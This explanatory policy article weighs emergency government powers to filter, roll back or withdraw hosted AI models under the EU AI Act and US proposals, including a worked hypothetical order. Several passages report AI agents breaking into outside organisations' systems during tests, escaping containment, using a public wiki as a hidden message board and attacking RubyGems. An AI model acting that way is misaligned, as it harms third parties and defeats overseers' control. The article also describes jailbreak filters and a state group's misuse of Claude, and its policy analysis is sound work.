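Anthropic complied with the June 2026 export order by switching off two models for everyone. The developer of a hosted model can take many smaller measures, most of them within hours, because it controls how the model runs. A good emergency power would cover these measures too, so that officials don't have to choose between a complete shutdown and doing nothing.

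### From a filter to a shutdown

The table runs roughly from the mildest measure to the most severe. The times are estimates for a developer that has prepared in advance.

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter on one subject | Most requests for help with, say, hacking | Some harmless requests on the same subject | Hours to tighten a filter, days or weeks to build one |
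| Identity checks or approved users | Anonymous use of a dangerous skill | Privacy, and access for people who can't prove who they are | Hours with an existing list, weeks to vet new users |
| Limits by country or customer | Use by known attackers or from one place | Every innocent user in the group | Hours |
| Rate limits | Large automated attacks | Slower work for heavy users | Minutes to hours |
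| Delayed release | Any public use of a new model | Sales, and a better tool for defenders | At once, but only before release |
| Rollback to an older model | Skills that only the newer model has | Quality, and products built around the newer model | Hours to days |
| Full withdrawal | All outside use of the hosted model | Every service that depends on it | Hours |
| Halt to internal use | Harm from the developer's own use, including tests that go wrong | Research, and perhaps work on the repair | Hours to order, much longer to verify |

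Filters have the best published data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in an automated test. With the filters, the model refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and cost about 24 percent more to run. Anthropic used filters of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, limiting them to a narrow set of questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The filter it added to Fable in June 2026 was narrower still because it targeted one jailbreak technique.

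A filter treats a criminal and a security researcher the same way if they ask the same question, but identity checks can distinguish them. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that gives fuller help to people who defend computer systems once they verify who they are. A developer that combined such checks with a filter would automate what German image sellers do when they screen a sale. Like those sellers, it would have to deal with customers who use front companies and borrowed names.

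Restricting access by country is cruder. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies more than half owned by entities in China, wherever they were based, because subsidiaries abroad had been getting around it. Individuals can also evade country limits by hiding their location with software that costs a few dollars.

Rate limits are useful against attacks that depend on a high volume of requests. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about thirty organisations, making several requests a second at the peak. A cap on requests would have slowed that campaign, though an attacker can spread the work over many accounts. A cap would not prevent the model from giving a single dangerous answer.

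Rolling back to an older model is quick if that model is still running. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began restoring the previous version three days later. When the problem is a dangerous skill rather than the model's manner, a rollback helps only if the older model lacks it, so someone has to test both models.

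A model withdrawn from the market can still do harm during its developer's internal tests. An OpenAI agent hacked into an AI company during testing, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), and Anthropic has admitted that its most powerful model broke into three organisations' systems during its own tests. Removing these models from sale would not have stopped the tests. Only a halt to internal use would have, and outsiders can't easily see whether a company has obeyed one. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026). A resident team could check such a halt in an afternoon, while inspectors arriving from Brussels would first have to learn the company's systems.

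### Copies that no order can reach

All eight measures depend on the developer holding the only copies of the model's weights. Once the developer publishes them, an order can force it and other websites to take down their download pages, but cannot delete the file from the computers of people who already have it. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the weights of Amazon's Ergo in about 75 minutes.

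An order achieves little once a model's weights have been published, as a case in Italy shows. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order could affect DeepSeek's app and hosted service, but the company had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, under a licence that let anyone use and change them. An Italian with the right hardware could go on running R1 without sending DeepSeek any data.

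Theft has the same result, even if the company never meant to publish the model. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on an internet forum. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies stayed in circulation. A government dealing with a stolen frontier model could prosecute the thieves and warn likely victims. It could also ask large cloud companies to look for the model on their servers, which might deny it to amateurs but not to a foreign intelligence service.

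Even a hosted model may run in several places. Amazon and Google also sell access to Anthropic's models, for example, and Amazon states in its Bedrock documentation that model developers have no access to the accounts where their models run. An order sent only to the developer could leave a cloud company serving the same model to its own customers. Officials would therefore need to send the order to the developer and every host at the same time, or attackers would move to whichever host was slowest to comply.

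### Who depends on the model

An emergency restriction on an AI model may halt part of its customers' operations, whereas an order restricting satellite imaging usually deprives customers of information. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed surgery. Suddenly withdrawing an AI model could cause similar disruption if hospitals came to rely on that one model for their records or for sorting urgent cases.

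Shutting down a model that can find software flaws takes it away from the people who fix those flaws as well as from criminals. The criminals may already have what they wanted, since switching off the model doesn't delete the attack code it has written.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June and advises German companies on how to prepare for losing a model. It recommends that developers write software so that they can switch models by changing settings rather than rebuilding it. It also recommends that project managers list the loss of a model as a separate risk and rehearse switching at least once, either to a second supplier or to a model on their own machines. These preparations cost little, and they would also make a government more willing to restrict a model, because the order would do less damage.

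### How long the danger lasts

A picture of parked aircraft loses most of its value to an attacker once the aircraft have moved, so even a badly planned delay in releasing it gives some protection.

A model doesn't go stale in this way. If it can break into a common type of server today, it can do so next month unless someone has repaired the servers. Repairs spread slowly. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, examined a serious flaw in Log4j, a small program inside much other software. A repair had been available since December 2021, but the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer.

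An emergency restriction on a model should come with a plan for securing vulnerable systems while the restriction lasts. Without a plan, officials will face the same danger when the restriction expires and will be tempted to extend it indefinitely. They also can't wait for the danger to disappear completely, because some neglected machines will never be secured. A sensible aim is to keep the restriction until the most exposed systems are safe.

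### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has had a power designed for this since 2 August 2026. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows it to request three kinds of measure from a "provider", the EU AI Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market:

1. The provider complies with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation.
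2. It reduces a risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" across the EU.
3. It restricts the model's availability, withdraws the model or recalls it.

The third and most severe kind of measure has no trigger of its own. The Commission needs only to find it "necessary and appropriate". Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reads the list as running from mild to severe, with market restrictions for the most extreme case, and a Commission spokesman has described it similarly. EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate. Still, a company would be safer if the text itself required stronger grounds for a recall than for a demand to supply a missing document.

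The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning products built on models. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while recall takes it out of service for existing ones. A provider can do both with a hosted model through its servers, but it can at best withdraw an open-weight model.

Article 93 uses the word "request", but ignoring a requested measure is among the grounds for the Act's 3 percent fine, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act. Christoph puts that fine at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

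### The slow route and the fast one

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission, describes an ordinary procedure in which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If they fail, it can demand documents and then evaluate the model. It may hold a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If the company offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour.

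A panel of 60 independent scientists can speed up the process by sending the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, if a majority of its members agree. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

The European Commission gave itself a faster route because two weeks is a long time during a wave of cyberattacks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find a "prima facie" infringement, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

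The second condition separates this power from the American satellite order, which can interrupt a company that has done nothing wrong. A developer could obey every rule and still discover that its model was unexpectedly good at hacking. In practice the Commission might still be able to act, because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and criminals' use of a model to do harm suggests that its provider did not reduce them enough.

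The regulation sets no maximum length for an interim measure and names no official who must approve it. Its rules on evidence are better, because the Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own staff have, including to the weights and the servers. It can also make the provider turn off logging so that the provider doesn't see what the evaluators are testing. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

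A company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, but that period doesn't apply to an interim order. For those orders, Article 94 of the AI Act applies a rule from EU product law, under which an authority must normally hear the company first, with at least 10 working days' notice. If the matter is too urgent, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The company can also ask the EU's courts to suspend the decision.

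A developer that challenged an emergency ban in court might have a good argument. Parliament and the member states authorized the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and a judge could doubt that the power to ban a product, even briefly, is a procedural detail. Article 93 of the EU AI Act helps the Commission because it already mentions withdrawal, but only as something the Commission may request.

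### Borders and laboratories

Another weakness of the European power is that it covers only the EU market, while hackers can attack a hospital in Lyon from anywhere. If the Commission had a model withdrawn only in Europe, the hospital's own security staff would lose access to it while attackers elsewhere kept theirs. For cyberattacks, the Commission would do better to request a filter, which the developer would probably apply worldwide to avoid maintaining two versions. Withdrawing a model from the EU market makes more sense when the harm comes from European customers' own use of it.

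Internal use is another gap. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes a company's own model when it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a stranger is hardly purely internal, but legislators didn't write the law with such cases in mind. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October, when the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such agents.

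### What the Commission has done with its powers

By late November the Commission had asked many questions but had not announced a restriction on any model. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies not already in informal talks with the office.

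On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September researchers described an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software for programmers. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters the same day that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen calls this statement the first public mention of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

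The follow-up was more cautious. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the European Commission reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market.

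It has reasons for restraint besides timidity. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has recommended at least 160 by 2030. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Recalling a leading American model would quickly cause a serious trade dispute.

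### Proposals in the United States

The SAFE AI Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the House "kill switch" bill would each give American officials some emergency power over dangerous models. The Center for American Progress takes the risk of abuse more seriously, because its proposal adds mandatory disclosure and court review.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's definition of a full shutdown included only copies under the developer's control, which was realistic because developers cannot shut down copies that others run from published weights. Large computing centres would have needed a similar ability for their customers' models. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The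 bill did not specify when a government could order a shutdown.

Existing American agencies can investigate AI developers more easily than they can stop a model. According to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers in September, with the assurance "We're not telling them to stop". To halt an unfair business practice quickly, the FTC would ordinarily have to ask a federal judge for an injunction.

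### A hypothetical order

In this invented case, an American developer hosts its model, Harrow, and also sells it through two cloud companies. Hospitals use Harrow to write up patient notes. One Monday, the maintainers of a file-transfer program used by 200,000 organisations discover that criminals are breaking in through a previously unknown flaw. Harrow's developer checks its records and finds that 40 accounts used the model to find the flaw and write the attack. The developer closes the accounts, but the criminals open new ones with stolen payment cards. The maintainers need three days to write a fix, and their users will need longer to install it.

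Officials should first find out whether the criminals could switch to another model. Government testers give the file-transfer program to Harrow and to the best open-weight model, 20 times each. Harrow finds the flaw 14 times and the open-weight model finds it once, so restricting Harrow would take an advantage away from the criminals. If the open-weight model had found it 13 times, an order would mostly hurt Harrow's customers, and the testers would do more good by helping to fix the flaw.

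If Congress had copied the rules for satellite orders, a named cabinet secretary would have to decide personally and choose the narrowest, shortest and mildest restriction that would work. The secretary would therefore restrict only requests to find or exploit flaws in file-transfer software. The developer and both cloud companies would have to filter those requests, limit how fast new accounts could send them, and exempt the software's maintainers and other verified defenders.

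Suppose Harrow receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them from the attackers, and the filter works as well as Anthropic's did in its test. It stops about 956 of the attackers' requests and wrongly refuses about 38,000 harmless ones. Nearly 98 percent of the refusals are mistakes, which will infuriate those users, but more than 99 percent of ordinary requests still go through, so the hospitals should notice almost nothing. A full withdrawal would stop the other 44 attack requests but would also block about 10 million harmless ones.

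The order needs some important terms that the satellite rules would leave out, including an end date. Here it lasts 14 days, which allows three for the repair and eleven for the most exposed organisations to install it. The secretary can renew it once for another 14 days with fresh evidence, and after that only a judge can renew it. Similarly, under European data protection law, urgent measures that a national authority takes outside the normal procedure can last at most three months.

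| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary signs the order and sends it to the developer and both cloud companies |
| 1 | The filter and the list of verified defenders are working |
| 2 | The government publishes the order's scope, its general reason and its end date |
| 3 | The maintainers release the repair |
| 5 | Independent testers report whether the filter works |
| 7 | A judge hears any objection from the companies or their customers |
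| 14 | The order ends unless the secretary renews it |

The public notice can leave out the flaw until the repair is ready. Customers need to know that a restriction exists, or they will waste hours looking for faults in their own software, and reporters need enough information to ask whether it was justified. A fuller account should follow within a few months, including how many attacks the filter stopped. Satellite orders require no such notice to anyone outside the government and the companies.

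The law should also protect essential users. Hospitals and emergency services could register in advance and agree on an older model as a fallback. Suppose the testers report on day 5 that criminals have learned to get past the filter. The secretary then orders a rollback to Harrow's predecessor, which found the flaw in none of its 20 attempts. Registered hospitals get six hours' warning and then use the older model to write notes, which it does slightly less well. The maintainers keep access to Harrow. A full withdrawal would be right only if the older model were dangerous too, or if Harrow had begun attacking systems without instructions.

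Independent advice is hard to arrange. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from an order, and the officials who want the order are also hard to trust as judges of it. Martino Lena argues that European regulators still depend partly on companies' own criteria, including those for deciding when an evaluation is conclusive. If a government starts looking for independent experts on day 0, it will not have them until after the order has ended. The testers in this example could report by day 5 only because they already had a contract and access to Harrow, and had done no recent work for its developer.

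### The case against the power

The most serious objection is that officials could abuse the power. Any trigger broad enough to cover real emergencies will also cover some false ones, and an official could use it to punish a company that had criticised the president or to help a friend's competing product. In August a federal court found that the government had already retaliated against Anthropic using a different power. The safeguards supporters can point to, which are the end date, the public notice and the judge, are weaker than they sound because courts often defer to the government on national security, much of the evidence would be secret, and two weeks off the market during a product launch could do lasting damage before any ruling.

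The best argument for creating an emergency power for AI models is that the government has already restricted them without one. In June 2026, it used an export letter and an informal request to restrict three models. Without a law, developers can still face such restrictions, but with no deadline or stated reason. A proper power might make restrictions more common by making them respectable, which is a real drawback, but it would give a wrongly restricted company something definite to challenge in court.

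Officials might also bypass the new procedure by making informal requests. The satellite order has existed since the 1990s but has no publicly known use, partly because it is easier to ask a company to withhold images. An AI law would need to cover informal requests as well, or officials could use them to avoid its safeguards. It could, for instance, require the government to disclose any request to hold back a model within a few days of making it.

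Some opponents worry that companies would hide incidents, because reporting one gives officials a reason to restrict the product. OpenAI did not file a formal report with the AI Office about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Nobody has shown that fear of a restriction was the reason, but the incentive is plain. A law could reverse it by promising the mildest adequate measure to companies that report early and heavy fines to those that conceal incidents.

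A built-in "kill switch" would be a security risk, because anyone who stole the credentials could cut off every hospital and company that used the model. This is a good argument against giving a government direct technical control, but not against an order that a known official signs and the developer's staff carry out after calling back to check that it is genuine.

A last group of critics accept the power but distrust the priorities of those who would use it. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should not focus solely on hacking and loss of control. She is right about ordinary enforcement, since discrimination and invasions of privacy also harm people, but a narrow focus is an advantage in an emergency power. A biased model needs correcting, and the people it harms deserve a remedy, but a regulator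 can usually investigate bias without acting overnight. Every extra ground for an emergency order also gives a future government another pretext for issuing one.
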